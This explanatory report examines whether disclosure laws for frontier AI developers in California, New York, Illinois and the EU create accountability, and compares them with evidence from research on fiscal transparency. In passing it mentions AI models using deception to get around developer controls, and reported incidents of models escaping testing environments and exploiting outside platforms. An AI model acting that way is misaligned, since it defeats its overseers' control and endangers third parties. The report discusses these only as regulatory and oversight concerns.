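# Do disclosure mandates for AI developers produce accountability? The evidence from fiscal transparency

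## What would it take for disclosure to make AI developers accountable?

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority. Legislators have long placed such duties on food manufacturers, banks, chemical plants and companies that sell shares to the public. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish or report to officials how they manage the severe risks of their models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers.

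Much of this information comes in a few standard forms. A model card describes an AI model's intended uses, its known limits, and the tests the developer ran on it. Labs call the longer versions system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across its models. It can cover, for example, which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In an incident report, a developer notifies an authority of a critical safety incident, which is an event serious enough that the law requires the developer to report it.

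Supporters expect disclosure to make companies answer for what they do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, summed up the approach as "trust but verify". Developers would publish information to clear standards, outsiders would check it, and authorities would collect reports of harm after release. The report found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and argued that greater transparency can advance accountability. Whether it does depends on what accountability requires, and on several steps between a company publishing a document and changing how it behaves.

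### What counts as accountability

Taken literally, accountability is little more than bookkeeping. *Accountability & Society* (Ackerman 2004), a paper for a World Bank workshop, shows how little that achieves with the example of an official whose colleague knows that he built 300 miles of highway last year. The concrete may have been substandard, or the budget may have called for 1,000 miles. The colleague may also be the official's subordinate, and so unable to complain safely.

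The political scientist Andreas Schedler, whose 1999 definition Ackerman quotes, divided accountability into two parts. Answerability is the duty of officials to tell others what they are doing and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity of some agency to punish officials who violate their duties.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) turned the same idea into a test for particular cases. In Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable to a forum when the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. A company that only posts a document on its website does not meet the test, because nobody in particular has the job of examining the document or the standing to ask about it. Bovens therefore treats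 transparency as necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of punishment. Schedler allowed that an act could still count as accountability without one of its usual elements, and others have argued that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because that possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The stricter view is more useful for judging a disclosure law, since on the looser view a law could succeed merely by producing documents and some discussion of them.

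Even the strict view allows for consequences other than fines, such as a ruined reputation or having to answer uncomfortable questions on television. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but can't order anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to press the minister. An AI developer could therefore be accountable without a regulator that issues fines, provided that someone was entitled to question it and that it had something to lose.

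A second disagreement, over timing, matters for safety frameworks. Bovens holds that accountability concerns past conduct. Ackerman thinks officials can also be held to account before and during a decision, and cites the American rules that require agencies to justify a new regulation before it takes effect. A safety framework largely describes what a company intends to do. If a regulator made the company defend those plans before a release, Ackerman would already count that as accountability, whereas Bovens would count it only once somebody compared the framework with what the company did.

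In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), Jonathan Fox, who studies accountability in development, challenges the assumption that transparency leads to accountability. Fox points out that transparency works through shame, and that the shameless may not mind exposure. Fox instead asks what kinds of transparency lead to what kinds of accountability, and under what conditions. Two distinctions help to answer this question.

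- Transparency is clear when it gives reliable information about how an institution behaves: who decided what, and with what results. It is opaque when the institution releases information that does not reveal its behaviour, or that turns out to be unreliable.
- Accountability is soft when an institution has to answer questions about its conduct. It is hard when the institution also faces sanctions, or has to compensate people or put things right.

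A model card that says only that the developer carried out extensive safety testing would be opaque. A card that lists each test, its result, and the score at which the company would have held the model back would be much closer to clear. Clear information lets people ask the company pointed questions, which is a start on soft accountability. Disclosure alone cannot produce hard accountability, which requires an institution with the power to impose a penalty.

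### From a published document to changed conduct

The most detailed account of how disclosure changes behaviour comes from research on American consumer, environmental and financial rules. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the example of restaurants in Los Angeles County, which since 1998 have had to display in the window a letter grade, from A to C, from their latest hygiene inspection. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped.

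This rests on what the three researchers call the action cycle. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper by the three and a fourth researcher, describes a cycle in which a transparency system produces new information, users take it in and act on it, and disclosers notice what users have done and respond. To study accountability, it helps to divide the cycle slightly differently, into five links: the discloser publishes information, someone finds and understands it, that person acts, the discloser suffers a consequence, and the discloser changes its conduct.

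Any of the five can fail. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test the final version of every model for whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Under pressure to release a model, it tests only an early version, then trains the model further and ships it.

1. Publication. In the model card the company writes that it tested the model for biological risk. That is true of the early version, and no reader can discover that the final one went untested. This is strategic opacity: the company meets a disclosure rule in a way that keeps the damaging part from view.
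2. Finding and understanding. Suppose instead that the company gives the date of the tests on page 140 of the card and the date of the last training run in an appendix. Nobody puts the two together.
3. Action. A researcher does put them together and writes about it. But the researcher has no right to an answer from the company, and no official has the job of following up. Customers who see the post have already built products on the model, and they stay.
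4. Cost. A newspaper picks up the story, and the regulator takes a look. It concludes that the law required a framework and a model card, and that the company published both. Sales hold up.
5. Conduct. Suppose the regulator does impose a fine. The company pays it and rewrites its framework, which now promises tests on "a representative version" of each model. The next model also goes out untested in its final form, this time in full compliance.

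The fifth failure, in which disclosure changes behaviour without achieving the policy's goal, is easy to miss because the change can look like success. *Full Disclosure* distinguishes policies that have effects from policies that are effective, using food labels as an example. If shoppers read the label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed what they buy without reducing heart disease, which was the law's purpose. Real cases are often mixed. Fung and colleagues note that manufacturers reduced their overall toxic releases after American factories had to report them, although some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals and others only changed how they estimated or defined the quantities.

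The middle links hold only if information becomes "embedded" in decisions that people already make, according to Fung and colleagues (2004). The information must be worth something to them, arrive at the right time and place in a usable format, and be comprehensible. The grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, and customers can read it at a glance. State schemes to disclose medical errors had failed as of 2004, even though such errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. Officials struggled to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, accurate reporting was hard to enforce, and most patients ignored hospital report cards and followed the advice of doctors and family. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little impact because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions in the one they had.

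Few members of the public will read a long technical document, but an intermediary such as a journalist, watchdog, analyst or researcher can turn disclosures into something others can act on. Environmental groups did this with the toxic emissions data by ranking factories and letting people search by zip code.

The same conditions apply to disclosers. Managers respond when the public's reaction affects something they care about, such as profit, market share or reputation, and when they can understand that reaction. The Transparency Policy Project, which the same researchers run, lists ten design principles from the book, including imposing sanctions and strengthening enforcement. Fung (2013) argues more broadly that society's political and economic structures should enable people to act on what they learn.

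Restaurant grading differs from AI disclosure in two ways. First, a public inspector sets the grade, whereas a developer writes its own model card. Second, diners who avoid a dirty kitchen protect their own health. An AI company's customers have much less reason to check whether its model could help a stranger build a weapon, since most of that harm would fall on other people. Consumer choice is therefore likely to put little pressure on developers, and more of it will have to come from regulators, courts, legislators and organised groups. *Full Disclosure* describes this kind of political pressure. For example, community organisations have used mortgage lending data to press banks to improve their practices.

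Organizations sometimes respond to a disclosure law before the public uses the information. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their emissions came out, according to Fung and colleagues, and food companies introduced healthier product lines well before labels became compulsory. A disclosure law may therefore change conduct without any visible public reaction, and the absence of one in the first year does not prove that the law has failed.

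### Why look at government budgets?

Governments have long tried the same idea on themselves through fiscal transparency, which means full, clear, reliable and timely public reporting on their finances. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, issued a code of good practice on fiscal transparency in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and a new version in 2014. According to *The Impacts of Fiscal Openness* (de Renzio and Wehner, 2017), the new version sets benchmarks for fiscal reporting, forecasting and budgeting, and the management of fiscal risks. It is also the first to encourage governments to let citizens take part in budget deliberations.

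Other bodies also wrote norms. In December 2012, the United Nations General Assembly endorsed principles that include a right of citizens to fiscal information. In 2015, the council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, recommended that budget documents and data be open and accessible. National laws also moved toward transparency, though unevenly. A 2011 review of budget laws in over a hundred countries found that more than half explicitly mentioned transparency.

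These norms follow the budget cycle. Each year, a government drafts a budget, the legislature approves it, ministries raise and spend the money, and auditors and others examine the results. Each stage has its own documents. The OECD's *Budget transparency* reports how many member countries publish each document, based on surveys from 2022 and 2023.

| Stage | Document | OECD countries that publish it |
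|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Pre-budget statement | 20 of 35 |
| Drafting | Budget proposal | 35 of 35 |
| Approval | Approved budget | 35 of 35 |
| Spending | Reports during the year | 32 of 34 |
| Spending | Mid-year report | 25 of 35 |
| Examination | Year-end financial statements | 34 of 34 |

Reports on fiscal risks, the events that could disrupt a government's finances, are the least common document in the survey, with 13 of 35 countries publishing one. They are also the closest equivalent in public finance to what the AI laws require of developers.

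The World Bank has argued that open budgets curb corruption and waste, raise more revenue and make citizens trust their government more. But de Renzio and Wehner cite one sceptic who warned that too much exposure could politicise fiscal policy and make it less effective, and others who warned that openness without credible means of accountability could simply leave citizens frustrated.

Fiscal transparency is a useful comparison because AI developers are in much the same position as finance ministries. A finance ministry reports on itself, knows far more than its readers do, and has reasons to look good. Its budgets and financial reports are technical, and according to the OECD, members of parliament acknowledge the progress but still find them complex and inaccessible. However, AI developers answer to shareholders and customers rather than voters, which limits how far the lessons apply.

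Budget openness is also a useful comparison because economists and political scientists have studied it for decades, while AI disclosure laws are too new to have much of a record. De Renzio and Wehner found that advocates had often turned a single success story into "best practice", or cited statistical studies without mentioning their weaknesses. To base the debate on stronger evidence, they gathered 38 empirical studies from 1991 to early 2015, of which 23 dealt with transparency, 14 with public participation in budgeting, and one with both.

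## What must AI developers disclose, and to whom?

California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with it. Under all of these rules, developers publish documents they write about themselves and give more sensitive information to officials in confidence. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an external audit.

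### How a stricter bill became a disclosure law

The American laws grew out of a tougher bill that failed. SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on AI developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely if its risks passed a certain level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules up to June 2026, calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Industry objected strongly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

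Newsom also asked for expert advice, which led to the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues. They took no position on any particular bill. They argued for "trust but verify", citing consumer products and energy policy, where they saw benefits in using an industry's expertise while independently verifying its safety claims. They thought transparency alone was often insufficient, because someone still has to check what a company publishes, and employees or outside testers may know things it has not disclosed. They therefore favoured protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders who evaluate models a "safe harbor", or legal protection. Reports of harm after release would complement these measures, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure.

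SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, became law in September 2025. It adopted the public documents, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but it did not make independent verification compulsory or bring back the shutdown requirement. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from RAISE after fierce opposition. The state's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much of the amended wording matches SB 53.

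CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. The legislature's own findings in SB 53 support this. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The act is therefore likely to change most for companies that had published little. For the others, the main change is that they can now be fined for a misleading statement or a broken promise.

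### Which companies the laws cover

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later rounds of training. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large developers have most of the duties. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model. However, the penalty clauses name only large developers.

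The European rules cover more developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, and providers whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* puts the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, with no revenue test. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

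The laws also differ in the harms they cover. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. According to CSIS, EU law also covers broader harms, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

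Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised governments to revise them as the technology changes. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers. If a developer keeps its training figures secret, it may be the only one able to tell.

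The table compares the rules. For the states, it shows the duties of large developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Covered | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations |
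| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, a safety framework, possibly redacted or summarised |
| For authorities only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; under the Code, a risk report before release |
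| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Secrecy | Redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Same | Same | Authorities must keep documents confidential |
| Own framework | Breaking it is a violation | Same | Same | No separate rule in the Act; Code commitments affect fines |
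| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual external audit | Commission may evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

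### Public documents

The main document that the state laws require developers to publish is a safety framework. Each law lists the same ten topics for it, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before a release, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) and the risks from models it uses internally. California and Illinois ask developers to describe their approach to these topics, and New York asks them to do so "in detail".

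The laws specify which topics a developer must cover but let it decide what to say about them. For example, a developer has to describe how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, but it can choose the threshold. It can also relax that threshold later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Once a company's framework is in force, failing to follow it is a violation in all three states, even if nobody gets hurt. This partly settles the question of timing that divides Ackerman and Bovens. A framework is a plan, but the rule lets an attorney general judge the company's later conduct against it. The rule may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since vague commitments are harder to break.

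The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers must give details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, but need not mention risk. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A model card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

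Because the laws require summaries, a developer can publish a compliant card without giving the details of each test that would let readers judge the card's conclusions. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that others can verify claims about the model more easily.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. No official has to approve a redaction in advance.

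The state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts honest mistakes that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that misjudged its model in good faith would probably escape a penalty.

In the EU, *Article 53* of the AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. (California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013.) *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. CSIS lists publishing a safety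 framework among the duties common to all nine sets of rules it compares, including the Code, but notes that developers may redact or summarise what they publish.

### Confidential reports

A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. But a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The state laws therefore require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the responsible agency to agree to a different one.

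Developers must also report critical safety incidents to officials. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, Illinois's to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and New York's to an office within the Department of Financial Services. In New York, the developer has 72 hours to report from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding (New York State Senate, 2026).

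The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers four things:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, if this results in death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

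If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, none of the three states would require an incident report, even though the thieves could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The EU's Code would probably require one. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP, and two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

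The Code also requires signatories to follow their first report with updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk. They must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. The state laws require the date, a short plain statement and the reasons the event qualifies. Under those laws, a developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

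Incident reports filed with the states are exempt from public-records laws, so the public will not see them. California's legislature reasoned that publishing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Instead, each state will produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This removes journalists and watchdogs from the middle of the action cycle, so if a company handles an incident badly, officials will have to notice and act on it themselves.

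European authorities are entitled to more information, and to some of it earlier. On request, providers must give them technical documentation on how they trained and tested their models and what the evaluations found. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Signatories of the Code must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release. It includes the developer's risk analysis, its mitigations and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The state laws require no comparable report to officials before release, and state officials' main source on a newly released model is the public transparency report.

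### Outside checks

Illinois went further than the other states when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may set conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

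The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. It should show whether a company followed its framework, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework was strict enough to make the model safe. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may know less than the auditor about what went wrong.

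In Europe, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how. Evaluators can ask for any level of access that the developer's own employees have, including to source code and model weights. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators are doing. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These powers are stronger than an Illinois auditor's, but the Commission decides when to use them, whereas the Illinois audit happens every year.

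Employees can also report problems. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger or a violation. The protection covers reports to government authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate the problem, but not to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation. CSIS notes that RAISE has no whistleblower protections.

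### Penalties and the power to ask questions

Only the attorney general can bring cases for the main penalties in the three states, so a citizen or watchdog that spots a violation cannot sue over it. The fines are also small for companies of this size. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a much higher ceiling for providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. That ceiling is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

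Fines are only part of accountability. Bovens's definition also requires a forum that can question the company. California's act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not explicitly empower the office to question a developer about its framework.

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement that identifies their owners and names a contact for officials' inquiries. The responsible office can also write rules that add reporting or publication duties. Illinois requires a similar statement but does not give its agency the same broad power to add duties. The Commission has the strongest position, because it can demand documents and fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

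### Proposals for stricter and national rules

On November 18, 2026, California announced proposals that go well beyond disclosure (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency recommended them after consulting four outside experts. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent testing and verification would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

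These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. They would restore much of what California left out in 2025, including the outside evaluations that legislators cut from SB 53 and a version of the shutdown power in an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. The announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. California has already taken some steps towards independent checks. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

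No federal law imposes comparable duties. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light national law that would override state laws.

The administration's position shifted slightly after Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. An executive order in June made these reviews voluntary. CSIS reported that month that the state laws were inspiring a possible federal bill, but in his November announcement Newsom was still criticising Washington for failing to create any meaningful oversight.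 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to act as a national standard, since developers will offer the same models across the country.

The state laws already allow for some federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only federal rules that also required independent audits.

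## Does publishing budget information change what governments do?

The AI laws are based on the assumption that developers will manage risks better if they must publish how they do it. Researchers have tested much the same assumption about governments. They have found one case, in Uganda, where publishing figures probably reduced theft by officials, and reasonable evidence that governments can borrow more cheaply after they disclose more. Most of the other evidence is correlational, and the strongest recent studies are about audits rather than publication.

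### Two reviews of the research

De Renzio and Wehner chose their 38 studies from a list of over a hundred. They kept studies in English that tested a causal claim about "fiscal openness", their term for publishing budget information or letting citizens take part in budgeting. Nearly all were peer-reviewed or came from an established publisher, though De Renzio and Wehner included some working papers from bodies such as the IMF and the World Bank.

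Most of the findings were favourable. Governments that published more tended to have smaller deficits, better credit ratings, less corruption and less creative accounting. But only seven of the 38 studies were experiments or close to it. Two of the seven concerned audits, two concerned villagers voting on local projects, and one measured only how citizens' opinions responded to budget information. The remaining two concerned publication itself, one covering school grants in Uganda and the other emerging economies' borrowing costs.

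Five years later, Haus, Wehner and de Renzio (2022) updated the review in *(When) Do Open Budgets Transform Lives?* They emailed 55 scholars and practitioners for recommendations, added some studies they knew of, and cut more than 200 papers down to 32. They also applied a stricter standard for methods, requiring each study to identify a causal effect or at least rule out some of the obvious alternative explanations. In twelve of the 32, the evidence for a causal effect was convincing.

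| | 2017 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 38, from 1991 to early 2015 | 32, from 2015 to 2021 |
| On transparency, participation, or both | 23, 14 and 1 | 16, 14 and 2 |
| Experiments or close to it | 7 | 12 |
| Of these, studies involving audits | 2 | 11 |
| Left out | Pure theory; central banks' monetary policy; many projects run by charities or researchers | Pure theory; simple correlations; most projects run by charities, researchers or companies |
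| Backed by | Global Initiative for Fiscal Transparency (funder) | The same body and the International Budget Partnership (commissioned it) |

Of the twelve causal studies in the second review, eleven involved audits and one tested citizen participation in rural Russia. None tested what happens when a government simply publishes its own budget figures. The audits generally led to public reports, but officials who behave better when they expect an audit may fear prosecution more than publicity. Haus and colleagues raise this doubt about one of the Brazilian studies.

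Both of the organisations behind these reviews promote open budgets, and de Renzio worked for one of them when the first review came out. The reviewers acknowledge that much of the evidence is weak, so their own bias towards open budgets is less of a concern than bias in the studies they had to review. De Renzio and Wehner quote a warning that researchers have examined successful initiatives in more detail than unsuccessful ones. The second review asked experts to recommend important studies, which is unlikely to correct for that.

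### Deficits before elections

A government that wants to win an election can borrow to pay for popular spending and put off the cost until afterwards. Alt and Lassen (2005), in *The Political Budget Cycle is Where You Can't See It*, set out a theory of when this works. Voters want a competent government but can't observe competence directly, so they judge it by the services they get. If they can't see the deficit, they may mistake services funded by borrowing for a sign of competence. Every government then has a reason to borrow before an election. The more likely voters are to see the true deficit, the less a government gains from this borrowing.

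To test this, Alt and Lassen scored 19 OECD countries on eleven features of their budget procedures. The data for ten of these came from a questionnaire the OECD sent to national budget directors in 1999. Scores ran from zero for Japan to eleven for New Zealand, with an average of 4.2. They then followed each country's budget balance from 1989 to 1998.

In *Transparency, Political Polarization, and Political Budget Cycles in OECD Countries* (2006), Alt and Lassen found no significant change in the budget balance around elections across all 19 countries, which matched earlier research on rich democracies. They then split the countries into two groups by transparency. In the less transparent group, the balance worsened by about 0.6% of GDP in an election year and improved by about 0.5% the year after. Depending on the method, the total swing was between 1.1% and 1.4% of GDP. The more transparent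 group showed no such swing. When Alt and Lassen used the full range of transparency scores, the estimated swing was almost 2% of GDP for a country that scored zero, and it disappeared at a score a little above five.

The more transparent countries ran slightly larger deficits on average, so this result does not show that transparency reduces deficits. The countries differed in whether their deficits followed the electoral calendar, as the theory predicts if voters, or the journalists and opposition parties who inform them, can see what the government is doing. *Does transparency mitigate the political budget cycle?*, a later study of 99 developing and 34 OECD countries between 1970 and 2014, also found smaller election cycles where transparency was greater.

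The study gives each country a single transparency score, based mostly on a survey at the end of the period, so it cannot show what happened when a country became more open. Alt and Lassen also say they do not address the possibility that politicians choose transparency when they have nothing to hide.

### What comparisons between countries cannot show

That second weakness affects most of this research. Suppose a survey finds that countries with open budgets have less corruption. Openness may have reduced corruption, honest governments may publish more because they have less to hide, or a third factor, such as strong courts, may produce both honesty and openness. A comparison of countries at a single point in time would look the same in all three cases. Glennerster and Shin (2008) note in *Does Transparency Pay?* that other researchers have linked transparency to lower inflation, smaller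 deficits and more foreign investment, but that all of these correlations would also appear if transparency were a by-product of good institutions and a healthy economy.

There is evidence of reverse causation. In *The Causes of Fiscal Transparency*, Alt, Lassen and Rose (2006) traced the budget procedures of American states over three decades and found that both politics and the condition of a state's finances influenced how transparent it was. States with more evenly matched parties were more transparent and became more so over time.

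Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for other differences between countries, such as income. In one study that de Renzio and Wehner reviewed, countries with open budgets also had better human development, but the correlation disappeared after adjustment. Following the same countries over time helps more, because a country's fixed characteristics can no longer distort the result. Eight of the 38 studies in the 2017 review, all eight about transparency, only compared countries in a single year or period, which de Renzio and Wehner call the least convincing way to show an effect.

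Some transparency scores rely on governments' answers to questionnaires, with little outside checking, so a government that exaggerates its openness gets a better score. Most scores also combine many documents. Even if countries with high scores have low debts, a finance minister can't tell whether to publish better forecasts or more frequent spending reports. Similarly, a legislator couldn't tell from a general finding that transparency works whether to require safety frameworks or incident reports from AI developers.

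De Renzio and Wehner argue that the large number of compatible results on deficits and debt "strongly suggests a general pattern". That is a fair description of the results, but if the studies share a flaw, adding more of them does not remove it. Alt and Lassen, in *Fiscal transparency, political parties, and debt in OECD countries*, made a similar complaint about earlier research. They wrote that many people believed transparency had large benefits for public finances, but that the evidence was "less compelling".

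### Borrowing costs

Glennerster and Shin avoided some of these problems. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the IMF gave countries three new ways to be open. They could let it publish its staff's regular assessment of their economy, which had been highly confidential, and reports on how their institutions, such as banking supervision, compared with international standards. They could also commit to releasing more accurate and frequent economic statistics.

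In 1999, the IMF began to allow countries to publish its assessments of them. It already discussed most countries about once every 12 months, and that calendar largely determined when each country faced the choice. Colombia published its first assessment in December 1999 and Poland in March 2000, mainly because the IMF had discussed them in the same months a year earlier. Good economic news in Colombia could not have moved a date set before the policy existed. But countries could still refuse to publish, and those with good news were more likely to agree. Glennerster and Shin therefore predicted each country's decision from characteristics it had before the IMF's reforms, such as its income and the size of its debt market.

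They applied this to 23 emerging economies from January 1999 to June 2002. They measured the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with the United States. Spreads fell by 11% on average when countries adopted the reforms. They roughly estimated that this would save a typical country in the sample about 0.3% of GDP a year. Countries that had been less transparent gained more, as did those with small debt markets, where investors have less reason to do their own research.

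The 11% figure comes from a simpler calculation that does not use the IMF's calendar. The method that uses the calendar gives a fall of 50%, but that estimate is much less precise, and Glennerster and Shin say they have no convincing explanation for why it is so much larger. Both methods show that borrowing became cheaper, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Even so, this is not quite evidence that publishing a budget changes what a government does. Much of what became public was the IMF's judgement of a country, so the reforms resembled an outside evaluation as much as a self-report. De Renzio and Wehner conclude that the study cannot isolate the effect of fiscal disclosure. A lower spread also reflects what lenders did, and the government may not have changed. Glennerster and Shin suggest that investors may charge less because they are less uncertain, or because they expect a government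 to run better policies once its critics can read the IMF's assessment. Only the second explanation involves a change in the government's conduct, which is the last step from publication to accountability.

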